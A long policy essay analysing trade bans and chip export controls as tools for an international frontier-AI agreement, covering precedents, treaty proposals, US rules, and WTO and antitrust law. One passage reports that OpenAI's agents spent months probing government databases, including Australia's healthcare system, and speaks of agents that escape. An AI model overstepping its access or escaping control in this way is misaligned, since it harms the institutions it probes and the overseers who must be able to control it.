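Testing an outsider's open models helps people prepare for the danger but doesn't slow the outsider down. Members of an agreement could also refuse to sell it chips, block its access to their models or stop buying its products. Treaties on ozone and chemical weapons contain similar trade bans, which probably led some states to join sooner. The United States already withholds many AI chips from China, and in June 2026 it withheld two models from foreigners. It has not offered to restore access in return for safer conduct.

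### What trade bans have achieved

From January 1990, parties to the Montreal Protocol could not import the main ozone-damaging chemicals from non-parties, and from January 1993 they could not export the chemicals to them. They also stopped importing non-parties' refrigerators, car air conditioners and other products that contained the chemicals. They considered banning goods that were made with the chemicals but did not contain them, such as circuit boards, and dropped the idea because customs officers had no practical way to identify such goods. A ban on products made with an outsider's AI model would face the same difficulty.

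South Korea was expanding its production of ozone-depleting chemicals in the late 1980s and exported refrigerators and cars. It joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, and most accounts give the treaty's trade measures much of the credit. Taiwan is better evidence of their effect. The UN does not recognise it as a state, so it could not join, vote or receive money from the ozone fund. It still cut its use of the chemicals in line with the treaty, largely to protect its exports.

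Other states had different reasons. China and India held out until the fund existed. The American producer DuPont promised in 1988 to stop making the chemicals, before any of the bans applied. More than 160 parties have already ratified the Kigali amendment of 2016, although its own ban on trade with non-parties does not start until 2033, which suggests that many states will join without a penalty in force. Some probably joined with the future ban in mind, since American manufacturers warned the Senate that it would eventually shut them out of foreign markets.

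The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, sorts chemicals into three schedules by their usefulness for weapons and their importance to industry. Parties may not supply non-parties with anything on the first schedule, which includes nerve agents. Since April 2000 they have also had to stop nearly all trade with non-parties in chemicals on the second. The rules are loosest for the third schedule, which covers common industrial chemicals such as phosgene and accounts for the most trade. To sell these to a non-party, a seller needs only a certificate from the buyer's government stating how the buyer will use them.

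The American chemical industry estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. But the United States had signed four years earlier, and in 1985 Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons. The threatened loss of sales probably affected the timing of the vote more than the country's policy.

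Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are still outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. International inspectors later found that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons, so even the threat of air strikes did not make Syria comply.

In 1997, the companies that stood to lose sales wanted their own government to join. If a group of states refused to sell chips to outsiders, however, the companies losing sales would be in the member states and would lobby to lift the ban. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) cites an estimate by Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year.

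### How large a penalty has to be

The economist William Nordhaus modelled trade penalties in a 2015 paper on "climate clubs", whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members. The model divides the world into 15 regions and tests carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no club with a substantial carbon price holds together. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent brings in nearly every region. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff is not enough for full participation.

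If the tariff would cost a country $6 billion a year, the country joins if the carbon price would cost it $4 billion and stays out if the price would cost it $10 billion. Similarly, a threat to withhold chips is more likely to get outsiders to accept independent testing than to halt training, because testing is a smaller burden. The same is true of a threat to close the middle powers' markets to them.

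Nordhaus's results come from a model, and no group of states has tried such a tariff. The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, which is optimistic for the climate and more so for AI, since China is both the main outsider and a supplier of materials that members need. The penalties also work only once enough countries apply them. In the five-developer example, an outsider gained from joining only once three others had joined.

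### Three proposals for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The draft accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, which argues that such AI would kill everyone. Salib and Simon Goldstein propose threatening China with reduced trade unless it accepts a mutual slowdown.

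| Proposal | What is withheld | From whom | Who decides | How access returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | States without approved rules for frontier training | Participating states, using an international agency's findings | The state adopts the rules and shows that it complies |
| If Anyone Builds It | AI chips and chipmaking equipment; other advanced chips need authorisation | All non-parties | An international agency | The state joins and puts its chips under monitoring |
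| Salib | Trade with the United States | China | The American government | China agrees to slow down along with the United States |

Belfield's agreement would develop in stages. Chipmakers would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and report every sale to a registry. The registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then randomly check that chips were where the registry listed them, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any missing chips. Later chips would contain security features, one of which could confirm a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message. If a chip that should be in Frankfurt were in Shanghai, its reply would arrive too late. Members would wait until the last stage to withhold chips from states that lacked certified rules.

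Belfield and others estimated in an earlier paper that fewer than one in 400,000 chips are of this kind, so the ban would affect very little ordinary trade. It would also need few members at first, because the companies that control the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield admits that importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent a system that lets only some states have the technology.

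The superintelligence treaty is much stricter. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 computing operations, which would outlaw training models well below today's frontier. Trager and colleagues would only require a licence at that size. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. Under Article VI, AI chip sales between parties are presumed approved, and sales to non-parties are presumed denied. Outsiders lose access "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth", according to Article I.

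Restrictions on renting chips are looser. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that non-parties could still use chips in member states remotely, under the agency's monitoring, although members could end this too. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, defends a closely related agreement. The agreement would offer access to members' computing for socially useful work and ban imports of AI services from non-parties, which might otherwise undercut members by neglecting safety.

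Article XII of the treaty goes beyond trade and allows a party, as a last resort, to sabotage or destroy the hardware needed to build superintelligence if it has credible evidence that any state is trying to do so. The agency's council reviews the attack afterwards. Only parties can use the treaty's dispute procedure, so an accused non-party could lose a data centre because of another state's reading of the evidence. The action has to stop once the agency certifies that the dangerous work has ended, but that does little for a state that was wrongly accused.

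The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how states can deal with others that seek dangerous technology. North Korea is a weak example, because it built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. Iran is a more encouraging one, because in 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. But the United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran then gradually exceeded the limits. An outsider has little reason to change its behaviour unless it believes the penalty will be lifted and not reimposed.

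Salib's plan also faces this difficulty. China would have to believe both that the United States would throttle trade if China refused and that trade would recover if it agreed. Belfield's proposal handles this better, because a state could learn in advance which rules it had to adopt, and an international agency would check whether the state had adopted them.

### What governments do now

The supply-chain declaration China objected to was the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. Its ten signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the declaration, which uses the term "super intelligence" and notes that for some participants this means artificial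 intelligence. The signatories agree that they must protect sensitive technologies from theft and hostile control, and must also protect critical infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and data networks. Five working groups are to put this into practice.

The declaration contains no safety standard for models and no procedure by which an outsider could qualify for access. Jacob Helberg, the American official who convened the signing, said in a speech at the Hudson Institute that Pax Silica's aims were to win the AI race and secure supply chains. The declaration also does not cover the whole supply chain. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the Netherlands as a Pax Silica member, but the country, home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, did not sign in San Francisco. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips,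 did not sign either.

The American chip rule is much more specific. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed it on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Earlier controls covered shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. BIS had previously advised that its rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

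A supplier now needs a licence for chips that it knows will go to a data centre providing more than a set amount of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is the computing power of about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for such a company.

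Data centres that already serve these companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because the American government thinks buyers there are more likely to divert the chips. Singapore was included even though it had signed the San Francisco Declaration one day before the filing.

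The rule takes account of a developer's nationality but not its safety record. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the rule is meant to prevent uses of American technology that threaten national security.

Chinese buyers can also regain some access when the US government allows sales in exchange for money. Esposito and Sergi report that in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. The chips must first be tested in the United States, shipments to China may not exceed half of American sales, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff. Under an earlier arrangement, the government took 15 percent of the revenue from a weaker chip. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) criticised that arrangement for muddling security and trade objectives. The Carnegie Endowment (2025)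 noted that President Trump seemed to have received nothing from China in return for the H200, so the United States gave up a concession that an agreement could have offered in exchange for testing or incident reports.

The June 2026 ban on foreign users applied to models rather than chips and kept two of Anthropic's newest models offline for 18 days. In July, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) described the wider practice as a de facto licensing regime, in which officials use export controls to decide who may have which model. MacCarthy attributed this partly to a suspicion that Chinese users could use American models to attack critical infrastructure in the United States.

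France, an American ally, lost access along with China, and the episode gave foreign governments no standard to meet. In France, at least, it led to a promise of more money for domestic AI. All three measures serve national security and supply aims rather than enforcing a safety agreement. Even if they slow Chinese progress, they can't show whether Chinese developers would accept safety rules to have them lifted.

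### Chips made in China, smuggled or rented

A ban on chip sales weakens as the outsider learns to make its own chips. The Carnegie Endowment points out that China was trying to do this long before the American controls, so lifting them would not end the effort. The results so far are modest. Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working* quotes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Chinese production of AI chips would reach only 1 to 2 percent of American production in 2026. Huawei does not plan to match Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

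China could approach or reach parity with the United States in making AI chips within a decade if it keeps importing immersion lithography machines at its 2024 and 2025 rate. According to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, it imported about 90 a year in that period, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of that type. These machines are older than ASML's most advanced ones but can still make good AI chips. A proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would restrict both the machines and their maintenance, but it needs allies to cooperate. An agreement that withheld chips but not the machines would gradually lose its leverage over China.

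Controls can also help Chinese chipmakers by leaving their customers with no other supplier. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, argues that letting Chinese developers rent chips abroad was a deliberate trade-off that drew them away from Chinese factories. This argument has some merit, but the Chinese government protects its chipmakers anyway. Esposito and Sergi write that the government has reportedly said it will approve purchases of H200 chips only in exceptional circumstances.

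Smuggling seemed to be a small problem when Belfield wrote in 2024. His answer was the registry, with random audits, because training a frontier model takes so many chips that an audit would probably find some of them. Renting has turned out to be a larger problem. ChinaTalk's discussion estimated that in October 2026 China had about a million H100 equivalents of its own and remote access to almost another million in Southeast Asia, while the United States had more than thirty million. On those rough figures, renting cut the American advantage from about 30:1 to about 15:1.

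The November rule closes much of that route. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* reports that an index of Chinese technology shares listed in Hong Kong fell 13 percent in two weeks, led by Alibaba, which had rented computing power from a company in Singapore. The Hindustan Times column cites a Reuters report that tighter controls were noticeably slowing Chinese progress within weeks. These are early signs, and an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia at the time may have contributed to the fall in share prices.

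The rule also appears to leave a gap. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so a company could rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected centres and stay below it everywhere. Those 7,000 chips would be much less useful than one large cluster for training a frontier model, but they would work well for running one that is already trained.

### Retaliation and rival blocs

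China has shown that it can get some American export restrictions suspended by retaliating. In 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and China responded by limiting exports of rare earths, metals that factories need to make magnets and electronics. Within weeks, on 30 October, both governments suspended these measures, as TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) recounts.

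In the Trivium China Podcast episode *Nobody Knows Where the Line Is, and That's the Problem*, former White House China adviser Evan Medeiros discussed why Beijing targets supplies tied to American national security instead of the wider economy. Beijing has also begun to penalise American companies for obeying American law. A chip designer could then face punishment in the United States for selling to Chinese customers and in China for refusing to.

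Nick Brown, a think-tank researcher whom ChinaTalk interviewed about lithography, thinks a gradual, long-term restriction is less likely to provoke another rare-earths crisis. This is a good reply if the aim is to slow China down, but it does not help Salib, whose threat has to hurt soon enough to bring China to an agreement. If China responded with another ban on rare earths, the American government might have to choose between keeping its car factories running and getting the slowdown it wanted.

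Exclusion may also push the outsider towards other partners. Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* describes an official American report, written as the Chinese civil war was ending, that advised against severe restrictions on trade with communist China. Allies were unlikely to support the restrictions, which might also strengthen the regime at home and drive it towards the Soviet Union. The United States and its partners imposed severe restrictions anyway during the Korean War, and for a time these were tighter than the ones on the Soviet Union. Britain abandoned the extra restrictions in 1957 to recover its trade. China eventually broke with the Soviet Union, but for reasons that had little to do with the embargo.

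The United States would find it hard to build a bloc around AI today. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul thinks developing countries that depend on Chinese goods and investment will not choose sides, particularly if Chinese models are cheaper. He also expects a full economic separation from China to cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade.

The American and Chinese AI markets have already separated to some extent. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, while American officials are moving towards barring government agencies and companies from using Chinese ones. He cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. Banning them would hurt many American companies. China is also moving towards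 requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users. This could reduce the danger from open weights, but it would make it harder for foreign regulators to test the models.

The MIRI team responds to the problem of blocs by proposing that both the United States and China be founding members. The outsiders would then be smaller states, most of which depend on one or both for trade and technology, and no rival supplier of advanced chips would remain. I find no good answer to this among the objectors, but the proposal assumes that the hardest negotiation has already succeeded. Trade bans look much more promising as a way for a joint American and Chinese agreement to deal with everyone else than as a way to get China into such an agreement.

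### Leaving with the chips

A state could join an agreement, buy chips or build chip factories, and then leave. If Anyone Builds It argues that the factories are the greater concern, because chips last only a few years but a factory can keep producing them for many. The draft treaty therefore requires separate approval for sales of chipmaking equipment, even between parties. The agency must consider how likely the buyer is to divert the equipment or withdraw.

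Belfield and the MIRI team also argue that a stockpile soon loses its value. Belfield points out that companies have to keep buying new chips to compete at the frontier, because each generation goes out of date within months or years. This argument depends on members continuing to improve their own chips and models. If they have agreed to stop, a three-year-old chip is as useful for overtaking them as it was when new, until it breaks down. Research outside the agreement could also reduce the number of chips needed. The MIRI team acknowledges that danger but thinks such research would take a state with few chips many years.

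The draft treaty sets stricter terms for states that withdraw. Article XV requires them to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, to hand over or disable their large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. A government leaving because of a domestic election might comply, but one leaving to build a forbidden model would have a strong incentive to refuse. If it did refuse, the other parties would have to resort to sanctions or force.

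It would be safer for members to rent computing power to newcomers for the first few years and sell them hardware later. A newcomer that left would lose its access the same day, and nobody would have to enter its territory to remove equipment. Many governments would dislike depending on foreign data centres, particularly after June 2026, so the owners would have to promise not to cut off a member that kept the rules.

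### Danger from those left out

Exclusion does not protect members from an outsider's accident, because a dangerous model can cause harm far beyond the state that built it. If exclusion also deprives a careless developer of good safety methods, the developer's next model may be more dangerous. The Montreal Protocol faced a milder problem of cross-border harm, since a non-party's chemicals damaged the ozone layer above everyone. But that damage built up over years, so a trade ban that took five years to work was still useful.

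The MIRI team concedes that a single project outside the agreement could make all the members' restraint worthless, but argues that a project with few chips moves slowly and is easier to catch. There is some evidence that such a project would be slow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China's lag of about half a year would grow to 13 or 14 months if its developers could not follow American work closely, for instance by training on the answers of American models. That would give American regulators roughly twice as much time, although nobody could cut off all such learning, because ideas also spread through published papers and conversation.

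Seven more months would be valuable, but they would not make a careless outsider take more care. To achieve that, members need to keep talking to the states they exclude. The American and Chinese governments were talking while the new restrictions took shape. In September they discussed an emergency mechanism to notify each other of serious AI incidents, but VOA reported that it was not yet operational in mid-November. The chip rule took effect on the day Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen.

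Members can refuse to sell chips to an outsider and still warn it about an attack under way or a flaw that makes a model hard to control. They should share these warnings even when the outsider offers nothing in return, since a warning gives a competitor very little help in building a stronger model.

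## Is it lawful to penalise those that did not join?

Members of an AI agreement may lawfully refuse an outsider many things, but they cannot impose duties on it without its consent. Article 34 of the United Nations convention on treaties requires an outsider's consent for rights as well as duties. Article 35 requires the outsider to accept a duty expressly and in writing, while Article 36 presumes that it consents to a right unless it indicates otherwise. The parties to an AI treaty could therefore give every outsider a right to warnings about dangerous models, but they could not oblige an outsider to send warnings in return unless it expressly agreed in writing.

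The legal commentary *Article 34 General rule regarding third States* traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, and adds that it is not absolute. The main qualification is that a treaty's rule can become customary law if enough states follow it and come to regard it as binding on everyone. It then binds even states that never joined the treaty, except those that objected all along. No rule made specifically for frontier AI is close to becoming customary law.

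### Refusing trade and giving orders

The lawfulness of a chip ban depends mostly on what the states imposing it have already promised the outsider. In the 1980s the United States cut off aid to Nicaragua, reduced its sugar quota by 90 percent and finally banned trade with it. Nicaragua sued, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice held that a state may end trade relations when it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific obligation prevents it. The court did not regard the economic pressure as unlawful interference in Nicaragua's affairs, but it found that the embargo breached a treaty of friendship and commerce the two states had signed in 1956.

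A state may also set conditions for entering its own market, even when these affect what a foreign company does elsewhere. From 2012 the EU required airlines using its airports to hold emission permits for the whole of each flight, including the part outside Europe. American airlines objected that the EU was regulating them beyond its borders. The EU's highest court rejected this in December 2011, because the rule applied only to airlines that chose to fly to or from the EU. But China told its airlines not to comply, Congress passed a law allowing the American government to forbid compliance, and within eighteen months of the judgment the EU had suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents. A market rule that makes developers record their internal training runs could similarly be upheld in court but suspended under pressure from other governments.

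The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and a group of states cannot add an exception by signing a treaty among themselves. The draft superintelligence treaty has a clause that lets a party destroy dangerous hardware, but this would give it no right to attack a data centre in a non-party state. The attacking state could argue that an unfinished AI system there amounted to an imminent attack, but few governments would be likely to accept that.

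### The duty to prevent harm abroad

A state that stays out of a treaty still has some duties. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, crossed the border and damaged farmland in Washington State, and in 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible. The International Court of Justice generalised the idea in 1949, when it found Albania liable for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. Under this principle, a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states. It must take reasonable care to prevent serious harm, including harm by private companies, but it does not have to guarantee that no harm occurs.

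The court applied this duty to greenhouse gases in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. According to E-International Relations' *Climate Justice after the ICJ* (2025), states must use all means at their disposal to stop activities under their control from causing significant climate harm, which in practice means regulating private emitters. Advisory opinions are authoritative statements of what the law already requires, though they do not bind particular states as judgments do.

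International lawyers disagree about how far the duty covers AI. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, concludes only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed on their territory, and that this care extends to companies and individuals abroad. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that the industry's own warnings make international legal efforts urgent. The uncertainty is partly about the type of harm. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention cover activities whose physical consequences may cause harm across a border. A model that shuts down a foreign power station might be covered, but one that copies a foreign database probably would not be. France and the Netherlands have said that the duty of care applies to cyber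 operations, but the United Kingdom said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish this rule.

AI Central, a commentary site, reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents spent months probing government databases, including Australia's national healthcare system. To hold the United States responsible, Australia would have to show that the harm was serious, that American officials knew or should have known of the danger, and that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Probing that did no lasting damage would probably not be serious enough. But a case over a second incident would be stronger, because the American government could no longer claim it didn't know that such agents escape.

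If Australia could prove a breach, it could take countermeasures. These allow an injured state to temporarily suspend some of its own obligations to the state responsible, in proportion to the injury and after demanding that the breach stop. A state that merely disliked an outsider's policy could not do this.

The duty is too vague to replace a treaty, but agreements can make it more precise, even for states outside them. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may seriously harm its neighbours, because so many states had adopted the practice. If most governments required tests for dangerous capabilities before a model's release, a court might decide that a state which required none had not taken reasonable care. The Paris Call could therefore affect what the law requires of a state that refused to sign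 it, but only if its signatories carry out the evaluations they promised.

### A chip ban under trade law

Suppose the members of a treaty on frontier AI ban exports of AI chips to State X, which stayed out, but keep selling them to one another. All the states involved belong to the World Trade Organization, so X can complain there.

X would start with a good case. Article I of the GATT, now part of the WTO's rules, requires members to give each other the best treatment they give any country, on exports as well as imports. Article XI prohibits bans and quotas on exports. The chip ban breaches both. The AI treaty is no defence, because only the WTO agreements bind both X and the exporters. The exporters therefore need one of the GATT's exceptions.

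Renting out chips remotely is a service, and the WTO's agreement on services mostly protects foreign suppliers rather than foreign customers, so X would probably find it harder to challenge a refusal to rent it computing power.

The health exception in Article XX allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, if they do not discriminate arbitrarily or covertly protect local industry. The exporters would have to show that the ban reduces a real danger and that no reasonable, less restrictive measure, such as selling the chips under inspection, would work as well.

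Two older cases show how the discrimination test works. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require nets with escape hatches for sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the ban's aim but ruled against how the United States applied it, because American officials had insisted on essentially their own programme, refused shrimp caught with such nets if it came from uncertified countries, and negotiated seriously with only some of the exporters. The United States then began to accept comparable programmes and made a genuine effort to negotiate, and the judges upheld the revised ban in 2001. In 2007 the judges accepted that Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres protected health, since discarded tyres catch fire and breed mosquitoes, but they objected to its exemption for regional trading partners, which had nothing to do with health.

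The exporters must be able to explain why a chip is more dangerous in X than in a member state. They can if members accept inspections and X refuses them. But if X offers equally good inspections, the only remaining difference is that X has not signed, and the ban would probably fail. The Montreal Protocol's exception for non-parties that comply fits this reasoning well, and no government has brought a WTO case against the protocol's trade bans.

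The exporters would also have to accept limits themselves. China lost a case in 2014 over its limits on rare earth exports. It said the limits conserved a scarce resource, but the judges found that they served industrial policy. An AI treaty would attract the same suspicion if its members kept building ever larger clusters at home.

Article XXI, the security exception, allows a member to take certain kinds of action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security. These include action on trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States argues that each state decides for itself whether the exception applies, but two sets of rulings have rejected that view.

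The first was in April 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Central Asia. The panel, the WTO's equivalent of a trial court, held that it could check whether an emergency existed. It found that the conflict between the two countries since 2014 was one, and ruled for Russia. The panel left Russia considerable freedom to choose its measures, as long as they were plausibly connected to the security interest. But it added that the further a situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely a state must explain what it is protecting.

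In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against President Trump's 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States had argued that a worldwide surplus of metal threatened an industry its defence depended on. The panels did not consider this an emergency in international relations, which had to be roughly as serious as a war.

If the exporters fear only that X might one day build an uncontrollable model, their case resembles the American one on steel. If one of X's models had already shut down hospitals in several countries and X had refused to discuss it, their case would be closer to Russia's. Before such a disaster, they would have a stronger argument under the military exception, because weapons laboratories and chatbots can use the same chips. That argument is more convincing for a ban on sales to a military contractor than for a ban on sales to all of X's companies.

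### What happens when the exporter loses

A state that loses a WTO dispute can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges. The panel's ruling has no effect while the appeal is pending, so the losing state can block the ruling by appealing. The United States did this with the steel rulings in January 2023 and kept the tariffs.

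China, the EU, Japan and a number of other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. If China challenged a chip ban, Japan and the Netherlands, as an EU member, would therefore have to accept a final ruling. The United States and South Korea could block one by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security, and the case has produced no ruling.

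Even with a working appeals system, WTO disputes would be slow. China's steel complaint took four years and eight months to reach a panel ruling. WTO remedies normally apply only to the future, so a country that lost a case over its export ban could lift the ban without paying for the years it was in force. An outsider as large as China would probably retaliate at once rather than wait for a ruling, as China did with rare earths.

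The safest course is to ask the WTO's members for a waiver. In 2003 they approved one for the Kimberley Process, whose participants trade rough diamonds only with one another to keep out stones that finance rebel armies. A waiver formally needs the support of three-quarters of the members, but they normally decide by consensus, so one large outsider could block it. Without a waiver, the members of an AI treaty should make the ban depend on inspections rather than signature. This would give them a respectable defence, and X could regain its supply without joining.

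### Agreements among companies

WTO rules bind governments. When developers agree among themselves to penalise an outsider or to slow down, the obstacle is competition law (antitrust law in the United States).

A company may normally choose its own customers, but companies that jointly refuse to supply a competitor may break antitrust law. In a 1961 case, a manufacturer of gas burners complained that the industry's association had denied it a seal of approval and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for its burners. The association said it tested for safety, but the manufacturer said its competitors influenced the tests. The US Supreme Court let the claim go ahead because such a boycott would be illegal regardless of its motives. In 1985 the court limited this strict approach mainly to groups that have market power or control something a competitor needs. Cloud companies that jointly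 refused to rent chips to a developer for not signing a pledge could well be such a group.

A joint slowdown is at least as risky. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but condemn agreements to limit output whatever the justification. A promise to stop developing and releasing products looks very much like a limit on output. Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety among them. A society of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law.

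Felstead applies this to a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers pause work on similar models, and all resume once the danger is under control. The legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment:

| Conduct | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|
| Developers exchange warnings about attacks and flaws | Low |
| Each developer decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
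| Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Uncertain |
| Developers jointly commit to pause | High |
| Developers jointly refuse to supply one that did not sign | High, if they control something it needs |
| A statute requires the pause | Low |

Verification, notice to the other developers and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold. Felstead points out that they are also good evidence that the developers made an agreement. A developer that lost in court would owe three times the damage it had caused, so a cautious lawyer might advise against even a pause that a court would probably uphold.

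EU law allows more room for justification. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those whose benefits outweigh the harm, if consumers get a fair share of the benefits, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. In 1999 the European Commission exempted an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, largely because of the energy it would save. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. A short joint pause to repair a specific flaw resembles the first case. An open-ended agreement on the pace of research would be much harder to defend, particularly as Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that Europe's chief enforcer sees competition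 as a protection against AI risk.

### What a government mandate changes

If Congress required developers to stop at a certain capability threshold, most of the legal problem would disappear, since a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. A treaty would have the same effect if the home state had made it domestic law. The White House Accord would not, because it is voluntary.

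*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that US state governments can allow AI companies to coordinate on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court recognised a similar power in 1943, when it upheld a Californian scheme under which raisin growers held back part of their crop to raise prices. The state must clearly adopt the policy and, if private companies run the scheme, actively supervise it. In 2015 the court refused this protection to a North Carolina board of practising dentists that had driven cheaper teeth-whitening providers out of business, because the state had not supervised the board enough. California could probably authorise a joint pause, but it could not let the developers decide alone when the pause applied.

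The federal government can also use an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors to meet a threat to national defence. Participants that follow the approved terms have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. In Europe, companies have such a defence only when national law leaves them no choice, so official encouragement would not protect a joint slowdown there.

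### What American officials said in 2026

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for views on new ones in February 2026, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) quotes Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's antitrust division, as calling replacement guidelines "key to promoting certainty".

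In September, Dario Amodei included in his pacing proposal a request for what he called a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver merely to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. By October the request seems to have grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

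The Justice Department was more welcoming. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, the current head of the antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. That statement reassured companies that they could share technical information about threats as long as they left out prices, output and business plans. It would cover most warnings about flaws and attacks, but not release dates or the pace of training, which are the subject of any agreement to slow down.

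Companies can also ask the department for a business-review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. They should do so before agreeing on anything beyond warnings. But a letter does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so a competitor could still sue a developer that has a favourable letter.

### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

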